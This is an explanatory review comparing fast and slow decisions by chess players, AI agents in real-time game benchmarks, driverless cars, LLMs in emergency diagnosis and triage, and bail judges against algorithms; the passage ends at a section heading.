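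The published version, *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2026), covers more than 215,000 moves from about 3,600 games and includes two faster kinds of chess. The researchers left out each player's first 15 moves, which professionals often play from memory. For every later position, they used the chess program Stockfish 17, searching 22 moves deep, to find the best move, and recorded whether the player had chosen it.

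They compared moves by the same player in the same game, so the result isn't due to some players being both faster and better. They also adjusted for the number of moves already played, whether the player was winning or losing, and the time left on the clock. They adjusted for difficulty using the number of positions Stockfish had to examine to reach the full depth, and the gap in value between the best move and the second best, since a clearly superior move should be easier to find.

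Faster moves were still more likely to be the best ones:

| Kind of chess | Typical time for each player | Moves studied | Change in the chance of the best move per extra minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | At least 2 hours | 80,633 | −1.8 points |
| Rapid | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 62,825 | −10.8 points |
| Blitz | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 73,945 | −55 points |

The effects look very different partly because a minute is a small fraction of a classical player's time but a third of a blitz player's starting time. A fall of 1.8 points goes with an extra minute in classical chess, ten seconds in rapid and two seconds in blitz. Sunde and colleagues also sorted the moves in each kind of chess into ten groups from fastest to slowest. The chance of the best move fell steadily from group to group, by similar amounts in all three kinds, so a few obvious moves played at once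 can't explain the result.

### Choosing to be fast and having to be fast

*Complex decisions* (2026), LMU's press release on the study, is subtitled "The faster the better". In it, Sunde says that when measurable difficulty stays constant, "somebody who thinks for longer will make worse decisions". The players, like Staal and colleagues' residents, set their own pace, and they probably spent longer on positions they found confusing. Their slow moves could therefore be worse on average even if the extra time helped, so the result doesn't show that people should think less.

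The adjustments for difficulty would remove this problem only if the computer's measures captured what the player found confusing. A position that takes Stockfish little computation can still baffle a person. Sunde and colleagues therefore also used Maia, a program trained on human games to predict a person's move without searching ahead. Players did better when Maia's suggestion was close to the best move, so its suggestions seem to reflect some of what people find difficult. Adjusting for Maia's predictions left the link between speed and quality almost unchanged. However, the version they used imitates players rated 1,900, far below the professionals in the study, so its predictions may not reflect what confuses a grandmaster. Sunde and colleagues interpret long thinking times as a sign of difficulty that the player perceives and the computer does not measure.

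In the same data, time pressure also seems to hurt performance. Among moves that took equally long, players did 0.6 points better for each extra minute left on the clock in rapid chess, and 2.2 points better in blitz. This is also only a correlation, and the blitz figure is less certain because the time left varies little in such short games.

Games with different time limits give a better test because the organisers set the pace. Vidulich and Tsang compared standard and blitz games by 20 grandmasters who had played in both a traditional tournament in Wijk aan Zee and the blitz event alongside it, in 1998 or 1999. They matched 104 pairs of games so that each player faced the same opponents in both formats. Players had about three minutes a move in the standard games and 7.5 seconds in the blitz games.

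A chess program scored each move by how many pawns worse it was than the best alternative. The average loss per move rose from 0.20 of a pawn in the standard games to 0.38 in blitz, and 18 of the 20 grandmasters did worse in blitz. They made inferior moves more often (27% of the time against 20%), and those moves were worse on average. They may have cared less about the blitz games, which were a side event, but the difference is large, and it shows that even grandmasters lose accuracy when they have to play fast.

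In a second study, Vidulich and Tsang looked at 11 world championship matches, in which the players had 150 minutes for their first 40 moves. Moves that took less than a minute were generally better than slower ones, much as Sunde and colleagues found. The exception was moves 36 to 40, just before the limit, when the fast moves became much worse. After move 40, the players received more time, slowed down and played better. The champions' quick moves were thus much more reliable when they could have taken longer, although players who run short of time may have had a difficult game, which could explain part of the pattern.

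Other chess studies give only weak evidence that experts need little time. Burns found that results in blitz tournaments accounted for 64% to 81% of the variation in players' rankings from slower games. So the best players mostly remain the best under time pressure, but everyone could play worse without changing the order. Calderwood and colleagues reported that chess masters played as well in blitz as in slower games, while weaker players got worse. But they tested only three players of each kind, and the expert who rated the moves couldn't tell the two groups apart even in the slower games.

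Moxley and colleagues tested chess players' first ideas directly by asking them to think aloud for up to five minutes about each position. In easy positions, the stronger players finally chose the first move they had mentioned 73% of the time. In difficult positions they did so only 22% of the time, and their final choices were better than their first ideas. This supports Klein's account for familiar problems and suggests that experts should use any extra time when a problem is hard. But chess has a single aim, so none of these studies can show whether hurry makes experts neglect one consideration in favour of another.

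### Is a quick grasp of the situation uniquely human?

Sunde and colleagues use Stockfish as their standard of good play because it is far stronger than any person. They give it a rating of more than 3,600, against 2,839 for the highest-rated human in August 2025. If the two scales were comparable, that player could expect to score about one point in 80 games. This gives reason to doubt Sunde's claim in the press release that the ability to recognise what is good or bad about a situation, which he says people often have, "distinguishes humans from machines".

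Stockfish also reaches this level quickly. In the working paper, Sunde and colleagues report that it examined 6.5 million positions on average to judge a move, and that such programs examine 10 to 100 million positions a second on an ordinary computer. A typical judgement would therefore take it less than a second, while the professionals took 2.7 minutes.

Machines can also recognise patterns. Maia picks a move without looking ahead, and the version of Stockfish in the working paper uses a neural network trained on a large collection of positions to evaluate the positions at the end of its search. People and chess programs both combine recognition with search, but the programs search vastly more positions.

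Sunde also says that people who fail to grasp a situation quickly struggle to reason their way to the answer. His data are consistent with this, since slow moves were less often the best ones. But Moxley's players improved on their first ideas most in the difficult positions, so reasoning still helped them when recognition had failed.

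## Can AI systems decide well at the speed events require?

A chess position stays the same while a player thinks, so a slow player loses only time on the clock. A fire or a busy road keeps changing, so an answer that was right at first may be wrong by the time it arrives. The skill and speed of the chess engine Stockfish are therefore little evidence that a general-purpose system such as an LLM can keep up with events.

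An LLM needs time because it writes its answer in small pieces called *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. It reads the whole question in one pass, then normally makes another pass for every token it writes, because each token depends on those before it (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *Accelerating Multi-modal LLM Gaming Performance via Input Prediction and Mishit Correction*). A reasoning model that writes 1,000 tokens of intermediate steps before a ten-token answer therefore makes about a hundred times as many passes as a model that answers directly. Engineers can shorten the wait by having a faster program guess several tokens ahead and the large model check them all at once. This makes large models two to three times as fast, but a 20-second answer would still take 7 to 10 seconds.

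### Why a paused test hides the delay

Many tests of AI agents pause the simulation while the agent thinks. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *ROAR* that traditional testing software, such as OpenAI's Gym, waits for every agent to answer before advancing the simulation. An agent that takes 20 seconds therefore gets the same score as one that chooses the same action in 0.2 seconds.

In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) measure the delay that such tests leave out. They define *action age* as the time from when an agent observes the world to when its action takes effect. It includes the agent's latency and any further wait, for example until the game next accepts a command.

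Their example comes from Snake, a game in which the player steers a snake towards food and away from obstacles. The snake moved once every 667 milliseconds. A model chose to turn left, which would have been safe if the game had paused while it decided. But the model took 824 milliseconds to answer, and by then the snake had moved down a square, so the turn ran it into a deadly obstacle. If the model saw the board exactly as the snake moved, its turn could take effect only two moves later, at an action age of 1,334 milliseconds.

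### The same games, paused and running

Pan and colleagues built RealtimeBench to find out how much such delays matter. It has 180 tasks in six simple video games, including Snake, Tetris and Mario. The model receives a written description of the game and picks one of the permitted actions. While it is choosing, the game continues with the last action still in effect. Reaching a fixed target, such as 85 pieces of food in Snake, scores 100, and partial progress earns part of that score.

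Two models were compared on 60 of the tasks, with the games paused and running. GPT-6.1-sol is a reasoning model that took about 19 seconds per response. Jev is a *decision model*, which scores a list of permitted actions instead of writing out an answer, and took about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six games when they were paused. When they were running, it averaged 1.51 points and Jev 13.51. GPT-6.1-sol's score in Snake was equivalent to eating one piece of food in ten games. At the pace in the example above, the snake would move about 28 times during one of the model's responses.

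Jev's 13.51 is still a poor score, and none of the 13 models that Pan and colleagues tested averaged more than 16.62. These six show the range:

| Model | Type | Average latency (seconds) | Average score with the games running |
|---|---|---|---|
| JevK5 4B | Decision model | 0.25 | 7.42 |
| Jev | Decision model | 0.52 | 13.51 |
| StartLux 27B | Decision model | 0.82 | 16.62 |
| MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed | LLM | 1.60 | 5.95 |
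| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | LLM | 7.72 | 2.44 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | LLM | 18.97 | 1.51 |

The slowest models did badly, but the fastest model in the test scored less than half as much as StartLux 27B, which took more than three times as long. Once a model is fast enough to act before the situation changes, the quality of its choices matters.

The speed a model needs depends on the game, much as the best moment to decide in the first section depended on how much was lost by waiting. GPT-6.1-sol would probably have kept its lead in a game that changed once a minute. Pan and colleagues also ran it at only one level of reasoning effort, and it might have scored higher at a lower one. The models read descriptions instead of looking at a screen, so the test leaves out the time and mistakes that seeing would add.

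### A shooting game with four players

ROAR shows that delay can do serious harm even when models don't reason at length. Wang and colleagues built a three-dimensional shooting game for up to four players and turned off the models' reasoning modes. Each model saw the screen and a written summary, and controlled one character. In the cooperative version, four copies of the same model had five minutes to collect coins under fire from gun turrets. The game either waited for their answers or moved forward at a fixed interval of 250 or 40 milliseconds.

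| Player | Typical latency | Score when the game waited | Score at 250 ms a step | Score at 40 ms a step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1 Pro | 3.2 seconds | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 seconds | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Qwen-3.5 27B | 0.2 seconds | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Simple program following fixed rules | Almost none | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Gemini was by far the best player when the game paused for players to decide. At the fastest setting, Gemini did worse than the much weaker Qwen model, and the rule-following program beat them both. Across the whole test, the share of Gemini's shots that hit a target fell from 82% to 23%, and the share of times the turrets hit Gemini when they aimed at it rose from 31% to 89%.

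Part of this drop comes from a rule of the test. Each command lasts one step, and a character without a new command stands still. Gemini took 3.2 seconds per answer, so it could give about 90 commands in five minutes, while the game took 7,500 steps of 40 milliseconds. This penalty is smaller in RealtimeBench, where the last action stays in force. A slow system in the real world might also lose less if it could give a lasting order, such as "keep moving towards the door".

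Methods that normally improve decisions became less useful because they took longer. When one copy of Gemini controlled all four characters, the team coordinated better, but each answer took 4.9 seconds. Adding memory and several steps of reasoning raised the response time to 5.9 seconds. Both changes helped when the game waited for each answer. When the game advanced a step every 40 milliseconds, central control helped little or not at all, and the extra reasoning lowered Gemini's score.

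When models play against each other, their scores can hide how much delay hurts their play. In the version where the last survivor wins, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.54 to 0.33, while the scores of the two smallest models rose slightly. Wang and colleagues suggest that the small models scored higher because their opponents were weaker, not because they had become better players.

### Telling late decisions from bad ones

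A low score in a real-time game could mean that the agent's decisions were too late or that they were bad. A faster computer can only help with lateness, so bad decisions need a different remedy, such as better training, which won't help much with lateness.

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, found a way to measure the two separately. They wrote a program that aims and fires well in the shooting game Doom, then trained a small neural network to imitate it. They compared three players:

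1. The expert program, acting at once.
2. The expert program, made to wait before each action for as long as the network takes to answer.
3. The network itself.

In one experiment, an expert program hit with 95.5% of its shots when it acted at once and 86.8% when it had to wait. It decided by the same rules in both cases, so the drop of 8.7 percentage points came only from waiting. A network that waited about as long as the delayed program hit with 80.0%, and this further drop of 6.8 points came from worse decisions.

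When Shin and colleagues repeated the test on another computer, the network no longer lost points by waiting, but it still lost 5.6 points through worse decisions. It normally needs about 2 milliseconds to decide, far less than the 29 milliseconds between steps of the game. On the first computer, though, some answers took much longer, and the game advanced before they arrived. The same AI system can be fast enough on one computer and too slow on another, so a developer has to test it on the equipment that will run it.

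The network's bad decisions seem to have come partly from its training. It had learned only from games that the expert program played, so a mistake could take it into situations it had never seen. Shin and colleagues let the network play, recorded what the expert program would have done in each situation, and retrained it on these examples. Its accuracy rose by about 3 points on both computers. Adding the same number of examples from the expert program's own games did not produce a similar gain.

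Their other test simulates a factory inspection line. Each part reaches a gate 400 milliseconds after a camera sees it, and passes through unless the system has rejected it by then. The expert program did as well with up to 380 milliseconds of added delay as with none. With no added delay, the network's mistakes cost an extra 0.84 units per part. With at least 400 milliseconds of added delay, every decision came too late, so both systems let every part through, at a cost of 7.52 units per part. Improving the network's judgement would then have made no difference. In the first section's table, every second of delay adds the same cost, but here delay has no effect until it makes a decision miss the deadline, and then the decision is useless.

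These results come from a small network trained on a few simple tasks, so the percentages don't apply to LLMs. The method also needs an expert program that can take the AI system's place.

### Thinking slowly in advance

People work out rules for emergencies beforehand, as Green and Mehr did with their short list of questions about heart patients. AI developers can do something similar by using a slow model to write instructions for a fast one.

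In the method that Pan and colleagues propose, Jev plays the games and GPT-6.1-sol acts as its teacher between attempts. One round of teaching works like this:

1. Jev plays a set of practice games at full speed, and the system records what it saw, what it did and how late each action was.
2. GPT-6.1-sol studies the failures. It goes back to saved moments, pauses or slows the game, and tries other actions to see what would have worked.
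3. It writes general instructions, such as releasing the jump button before trying to jump again. Jev tries them at full speed, and GPT-6.1-sol revises them.
4. Jev plays a separate set of games with the new instructions, and the researchers keep them only if its score improves.

After two rounds of teaching, Jev's average on games not used in the teaching rose from 13.51 to 24.19, and it improved in all six types of game. Jev never had to wait for GPT-6.1-sol while playing.

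Both the teacher, GPT-6.1-sol, and the student, Jev, needed practice. When GPT-6.1-sol only read about the failures and wrote advice, Jev scored 13.08 after one round. Letting just one of them practise made little difference, but when both did, one round raised the score to 19.35. A strong model's advice may sound sensible but fail at full speed, so somebody has to test it under the conditions in which the fast model will use it.

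The same instructions raised the average scores of three other models. The largest gain, from 12.22 to 25.05, came mostly from one game, where that model went from 2 points to 65. StartLux 27B got worse in two games. Even after teaching, Jev covered only about a quarter of the distance to the targets, and nobody tested the instructions in a new kind of game. The teacher also relied on returning to a saved moment and trying again, which is impossible with a real patient or fire.

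### Can a program avoid the trade-off?

Zheng, Ren and He (2026) claim in *Program Distillation* that the trade-off between good decisions and fast ones is "not fundamental". They asked LLMs to write a short computer program for each of 27 tasks, such as balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft or playing Pong. The LLM repeatedly tried its program, looked at the score and rewrote the code. The finished program then did the task on an ordinary processor without the LLM.

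In the main comparison, ten LLMs followed the same procedure, and Claude Opus 5 wrote the best programs, which scored 0.728 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. The programs that the LLMs started from scored 0.204. The best of four standard methods for training a neural network by trial and error scored 0.656, and the better of two decision models not trained on the tasks scored 0.239.

One theoretical argument treats a system's real performance as its skill with unlimited time minus what it loses through delay. Suppose an LLM would score 0.9 with unlimited time but loses 0.5 by answering late. A program that would score only 0.7 but loses nothing to delay would then beat the LLM, 0.7 to 0.4. The argument doesn't show that anybody can write such a program for a given task.

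The experiments don't settle this either. The researchers compared the programs with neural networks and decision models, but not with the LLM choosing each action directly. The tasks come from Gym, which normally waits for each action, so a system would lose no points for being slow. The programs' lead over the standard methods also depends on which LLM writes them. Programs by GPT-6-Sol scored 0.655, no better than the best neural networks, and those by a smaller Qwen model scored 0.443. The neural networks were trained only once per task, for at most a million steps, and more training might have narrowed the gap.

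The results show that an LLM can turn some of its knowledge into a program that is both fast and fairly good, but the LLM still has to do the slow thinking beforehand. Claude Opus 5 needed 23 hours to write the 27 programs, or about 50 minutes for each. Another LLM, GLM-5.3, achieved the highest score, 0.746, but took about 400 hours because the researchers ran the procedure five times for each task and kept the best program. Writing programs in advance works well when the same kind of task will come up thousands of times and somebody can say exactly what counts as success. To write a program that assigns intensive care beds, the LLM would need a score that already fixed how much the duty to current patients matters.

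Planning a few steps ahead is another way to save time when the near future is predictable. Lin and colleagues tested this on a simulated walking figure. Their system plans three steps, carries them out, and checks whether the figure moves as predicted. It corrects small differences with little computation and makes a new plan only after a large one. This cut the number of plans from 500 to 282 and the time per step by 25%. The score fell by 7%, which most people would probably accept for the time saved.

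### Machines built for one fast task

Driverless taxis show what a system can do when a company designs it for a single fast task and improves it over many years. Waymo, which grew out of a Google project started in 2009, runs these taxis in several American cities with nobody behind the wheel, so the car has to react in time by itself.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025) appears to contain the latest crash rates that have clearly passed peer review. The study, by Waymo itself, covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 and compares them with police-reported crashes of human drivers on similar roads in the same places. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer crashes between vehicles at intersections in which someone reported an injury (confidence interval 87% to 99%). They also had significantly fewer injury crashes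 involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. They did not do significantly worse than people in any of the 11 types of crash.

Waymo has since published figures for more than 220 million miles, up to March 2026. Quartz (2026) reports that they show 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and describes the research as peer-reviewed. EVwire, a trade newsletter, describes only the method as peer-reviewed, so the new figures may not have been reviewed.

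The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, did its own analysis of Waymo's driverless cars. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that, over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. The crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little.

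These figures are good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers where they operate, but they have limits. The IIHS result is based on only 64 driverless crashes, and the researchers had to judge which incidents a person would have reported to the police. They also relied on Waymo for the mileage. Other companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Waymo's own comparison covers surface streets but not freeways, according to EVwire, and Quartz notes that the cars drive only on city roads that the company has already mapped.

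Injury rates for driverless and human-driven cars are hard to compare because driverless cars are often empty. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that about half of driverless crashes involved a car with no passengers. Among the more serious crashes, somebody was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. The driverless figure rose to 44% when Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap.

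A low crash rate also doesn't prove that the car makes better split-second decisions than an alert person, because the human drivers in the comparison include people who are drunk, sleepy or looking at a phone. Comparing Waymo with newer cars addresses a different objection, that the average human driver has an older and less safe vehicle. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than recent models with modern driver assistance.

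Rear-end crashes are the closest crash data come to a measure of reactions, because avoiding one usually depends on the driver behind braking in time. Jang looked at the more serious ones and found that driverless cars ran into the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle ran into them. For human drivers the two numbers were equal. This suggests that driverless cars brake in time and keep a safe distance. But if they also brake abruptly and cause others to hit them, the ratio overstates how well they drive.

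### Choosing what to save

Most of these tests have one aim, such as collecting food, hitting a target or avoiding a collision. In *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2025) used a task in which an agent also has to set priorities as it rescues objects from a simulated fire, flood or storm. Some objects are worth 5 points and others 1, and an object loses half its value if damaged and all of it if destroyed. The agent may therefore have to choose between a nearby object worth 1 point and a more distant one worth 5.

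When the fire was paused while GPT-5 chose each action, GPT-5 saved 73% of the total value. When the fire kept burning, GPT-5 saved 35%, the same as a simple program that followed fixed rules. Across all three kinds of disaster, GPT-5 took 4 seconds per decision and had time for only 9 actions, while the simple program completed 26. GPT-5 lost value because it was slow, whereas the simple program lost value because it tended to pick up whatever was close and neglect what was valuable.

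Combining the two approaches worked better. The researchers let the simple program act at once while an LLM checked its choices in the background and redirected it when necessary. This raised the average value saved from 19% to 37%. Replacing the fixed rules with a second LLM that planned several rescues at a time raised the average further to 44%, compared with 25% for the best LLM acting alone.

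In the example Zheng, Mao and colleagues give, the LLM redirects the agent to a handbag worth 5 points instead of a hairbrush worth 1. The handbag is also slightly closer, so the choice involves no trade-off. Other cases require weighing value against distance, but the researchers had already decided what each object was worth. The agents only had to save as many points as possible in time, which is much easier than deciding whose claim to a hospital bed should count for more. Crash rates leave out such choices too, because they measure how many collisions a car avoided, not how it would divide an unavoidable risk between its passenger and a cyclist.

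## How do AI and professional decisions compare in emergency medicine and bail?

When researchers compare AI with doctors and judges, they usually score predictions, such as which disease a patient has or whether a defendant will come back to court. They do this because nobody has set point values for emergency patients or defendants awaiting trial, the way researchers did for the objects in the simulated fire.

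Psychologists compared professionals with statistical rules long before LLMs existed. In 1954, Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and simple rules had predicted the same outcomes, such as which parolees would reoffend. The rule did at least as well as the clinicians in nearly all of them. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 comparisons and found that rules were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. The experts were clearly better in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

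One reason is that a rule gives each fact the same weight every time. Suppose one defendant has a 20% chance of missing court and another has a 30% chance, and a judge's estimates are right on average but each typically varies by about 10 points from day to day. She will put the two defendants in the wrong order about 24% of the time, while a rule that always gives 20% and 30% never will. In 1970, Lewis Goldberg found that a formula fitted to a clinician's own past judgements often predicted better than the clinician did, because it applied the same knowledge more consistently.

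Meehl also gave an example of when a person should overrule the formula. The formula may predict that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg can predict better. Bail researchers have since been able to test whether professionals can tell such facts from irrelevant ones.

### Second opinions on emergency patients

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's reasoning model o1 with two senior physicians on 76 real patients from a Boston emergency department. The model and the physicians each listed up to five possible diagnoses at three stages. Two other physicians scored each list against the final diagnosis without knowing whether the model or a physician had written it. The table shows how often a list included the right diagnosis or one very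 close to it.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, when a nurse first assesses the patient | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, the model succeeded with 51 patients and the two physicians with 42 and 38. By the time of admission, it was ahead of the better physician by only two patients. Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences only at the first two stages.

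The earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (2024), reports that at admission the model and the physicians could read the admitting doctors' assessment and plan. The gap between the model and the physicians may therefore have narrowed partly because both were reading what other doctors had already concluded.

The two physicians, both specialists in internal medicine rather than emergency medicine, don't seem to have been short of time. They wrote second opinions from the notes on other doctors' patients, and Brodeur and colleagues describe no time limit. The model wasn't hurried either. According to allenlimd's newsletter post *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, the researchers set its reasoning effort to high and let it write up to 65,536 tokens. The test therefore shows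 who diagnosed better from the little information available early in an emergency, but not who would do better under time pressure.

The study also didn't test triage itself, although the model's lead was largest at that stage. A triage nurse has to separate patients who need help now from those who can wait, but the hospital had admitted everyone in this sample. The facts given to the model and the physicians also included the nurse's urgency rating.

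### Is a better diagnosis a better decision?

Several outside experts object that the study covers only a small part of a doctor's work. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, notes that the model gave second opinions and did not make decisions in real time or manage patients. Brodeur and colleagues largely agree, calling the emergency test a proof of concept and writing that emergency decisions are often about how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately. They also acknowledge that the model read only text, while a doctor can see a scan or hear how distressed a patient is.

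Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* describes a patient with a blood clot in the lungs who improved and then got worse. The medical team suspected the drug wasn't working. The model identified the patient's history of lupus, which can inflame the heart, as a possible cause, which was correct. A team that had considered this earlier might have looked for a different treatment instead of a stronger dose.

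Another objection is that the scoring rewards long lists. The paper's most quoted figure, 89% for the model against 34% for physicians, comes from a different experiment with five written cases about managing patients. Most items on that experiment's scoring sheet added points and few penalised a bad suggestion, as allenlimd explains. One question about weight loss offered 19 points across 22 items, so a doctor who ordered only the most useful tests would score lower than a model that listed almost everything. In another of the written experiments, graders rated the model's plan "helpful" even though it proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease.

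This objection is much weaker for the emergency test, because Brodeur and colleagues limited every list to five diagnoses, though a doctor who stopped after two would still have had fewer chances of including the right one. But in the written management cases, unnecessary tests cost money and can hurt patients, so a score that doesn't count them leaves out one side of the decision.

The emergency scores also count every missed diagnosis equally, although missing a heart attack is far worse than missing a mild infection. In a separate set of practice cases, Brodeur and colleagues checked how many of the diagnoses that are too dangerous to miss were on each list at triage. The o1-preview model, an early version of o1, typically included 92% of them, not significantly more than the doctors or the older GPT-4 did. The emergency results don't show which patients the model failed. Wei Xing, another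 of the Science Media Centre's experts, notes that its errors could be concentrated among elderly people or those with unusual symptoms.

### Deciding who should be seen first

Triage is closer to a balanced decision than diagnosis is, because moving one patient up the queue makes others wait. *Under-triage* means rating a patient as less urgent than they are, and *over-triage* means rating them as more urgent. A low rate of under-triage is impressive only if over-triage is also low, because a system can avoid all under-triage by calling everyone an emergency. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, half of the 50 written cases needed emergency care, so such a system would send the other 25 patients to the emergency department unnecessarily.

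Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, tested seven LLMs on the records of 39,375 patients at a Greek hospital. They compared the models' urgency ratings with those emergency physicians had given at the time. On a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, DeepSeek v3.1 scored highest, at 0.47. GPT-5 scored 0.26 in its reasoning mode and 0.18 in its faster mode. The models generally rated patients as more urgent than the physicians had.

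On the separate question of whether patients needed a hospital bed, the faster version of GPT-5 made the more dangerous kind of error, recommending admission for fewer than a quarter of those the physicians thought should stay. Claude Sonnet 4 was good at sending people with eye problems to the eye clinic but poor at identifying patients who needed the shock room, which is for people in immediate danger.

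These physicians, unlike those in Boston, were deciding in real time. But Nedos and colleagues used the physicians' decisions as the correct answers, so a model would lose points for disagreeing with a physician who was wrong. The study can show how often the models disagreed with hurried professionals, but not which of them was right.

A smaller study in Hong Kong, *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026), used a better standard. Senior nurses rated 236 real patients from the notes made at triage, without seeing the original rating or what happened later. Compared with their ratings, DeepSeek-V3 under-triaged 4 patients (1.7%) and over-triaged 68 (28.8%). When the system looked up the local triage guidelines and similar past cases before answering, under-triage fell to 3 patients (1.3%) and over-triage to 30 (12.7%).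 Both kinds of error fell, so this was an improvement however a hospital weighs them.

Wong and Wong also checked what happened to the patients afterwards. The system with the guidelines had identified 124 of the 130 who turned out to be seriously ill, and the nurses who first saw them had identified 117. The system raised no more false alarms than the nurses did. However, it had an advantage, because the nurses had to assess each patient in a busy department, while the system worked from their notes. Any symptom that a nurse failed to notice or record was missing from the information the system used.

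The models' judgements were much closer to those of the nurses in Hong Kong than to those of the physicians in Greece. Even without the guidelines, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.80 on the same kind of scale. Part of the difference may be because the senior nurses and the model read the same notes, whereas the Greek physicians saw the patients. The mix of patients also differed, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable.

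### When the patient asks a chatbot

The highest rate of under-triage was in ChatGPT Health, a product for the public that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it on 60 written scenarios, each in 16 versions. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that the tool recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes but underrated more than half of the cases that physicians considered emergencies. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) puts the figure at 52%. In one asthma case, the tool mentioned early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but advised the patient to wait. It was also much more likely to give less urgent advice when the scenario played down the symptoms.

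Other researchers dispute how far this applies to AI in general. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), six models received the original prompts for a set of the disputed cases, and the under-triage rate was 17%. Every error was on the asthma case, in which the patient could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler. A clinician who checked the case doubted that "emergency" was the only defensible answer. The question format also affected the results. In one experiment, three models recommended the emergency department in their own words but seldom or never chose it from a list of options. In another, the list removed errors. These results show that a rate based on a few scenarios can depend heavily on one debatable case. They don't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, since they come mainly from other models.

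Other tools have done better. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a tool made for physicians leaned towards caution. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review of earlier studies, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2%, and no study reported serious harm caused by the AI. The 2% figure may reflect a stricter definition that counted only potentially harmful errors. Ranking these percentages directly would also be misleading because their denominators differ. ChatGPT Health's 52% is a share of emergencies, while the 1.7% from Hong Kong is a share of all patients, many of whom were never at risk of under-triage.

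A low average error rate doesn't help staff find the remaining errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots underestimated the urgency of a psychiatric emergency 23 times and expressed high confidence every time. They also expressed high confidence in nearly all their other answers, so a nurse could not use that confidence to decide which answers to check.

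### Predicting who will come back to court

A bail judge in the United States decides whether a defendant stays in jail or goes home before trial. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* describes these decisions as on-the-spot judgements that mostly untrained judges make with limited information and little or no contact with the defendant. Some courts now give the judge a computer-generated risk score, but the judge makes the final decision.

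In 2018, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published a study of bail decisions in New York City. They trained an algorithm to rank defendants by risk and simulated what would have happened if the judges had followed it. They estimated that the city could have released the same number of people and cut misconduct, chiefly missed court dates, by up to 25%, or jailed up to 42% fewer people with no increase in misconduct.

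This comparison could be unfair to judges, because they may have been weighing more than the risk the algorithm predicted. A judge who releases a risky defendant may have estimated the risk correctly but also considered the job he would lose in jail or the children he looks after. She may care more about violent crime than about missed court dates, or want to avoid treating one racial group more harshly. An algorithm that predicts only missed court dates could then look better than the judge only because its task was easier.

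*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) addresses much of this objection by studying bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city, where the law allows judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. Judges there saw the algorithm's recommendation and could override it.

The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, to separate skill at prediction from willingness to release people. Suppose a judge releases 800 of every 1,000 defendants, while the algorithm recommends releasing 700. The researchers would compare her 800 with the 800 the algorithm ranks safest. If she agrees with its ranking and only accepts more risk, the two groups will be the same. If she predicts risk better than the algorithm, fewer of her 800 will get into trouble, and if she predicts it worse, more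 will.

Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Angelova and colleagues therefore used the behaviour of defendants released by lenient judges to estimate how those jailed by strict judges would have behaved.

In one study of bail decisions, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. On average, the judges' decisions raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 24 more people missing court or getting arrested for every 1,000 released.

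### What the better judges seemed to know

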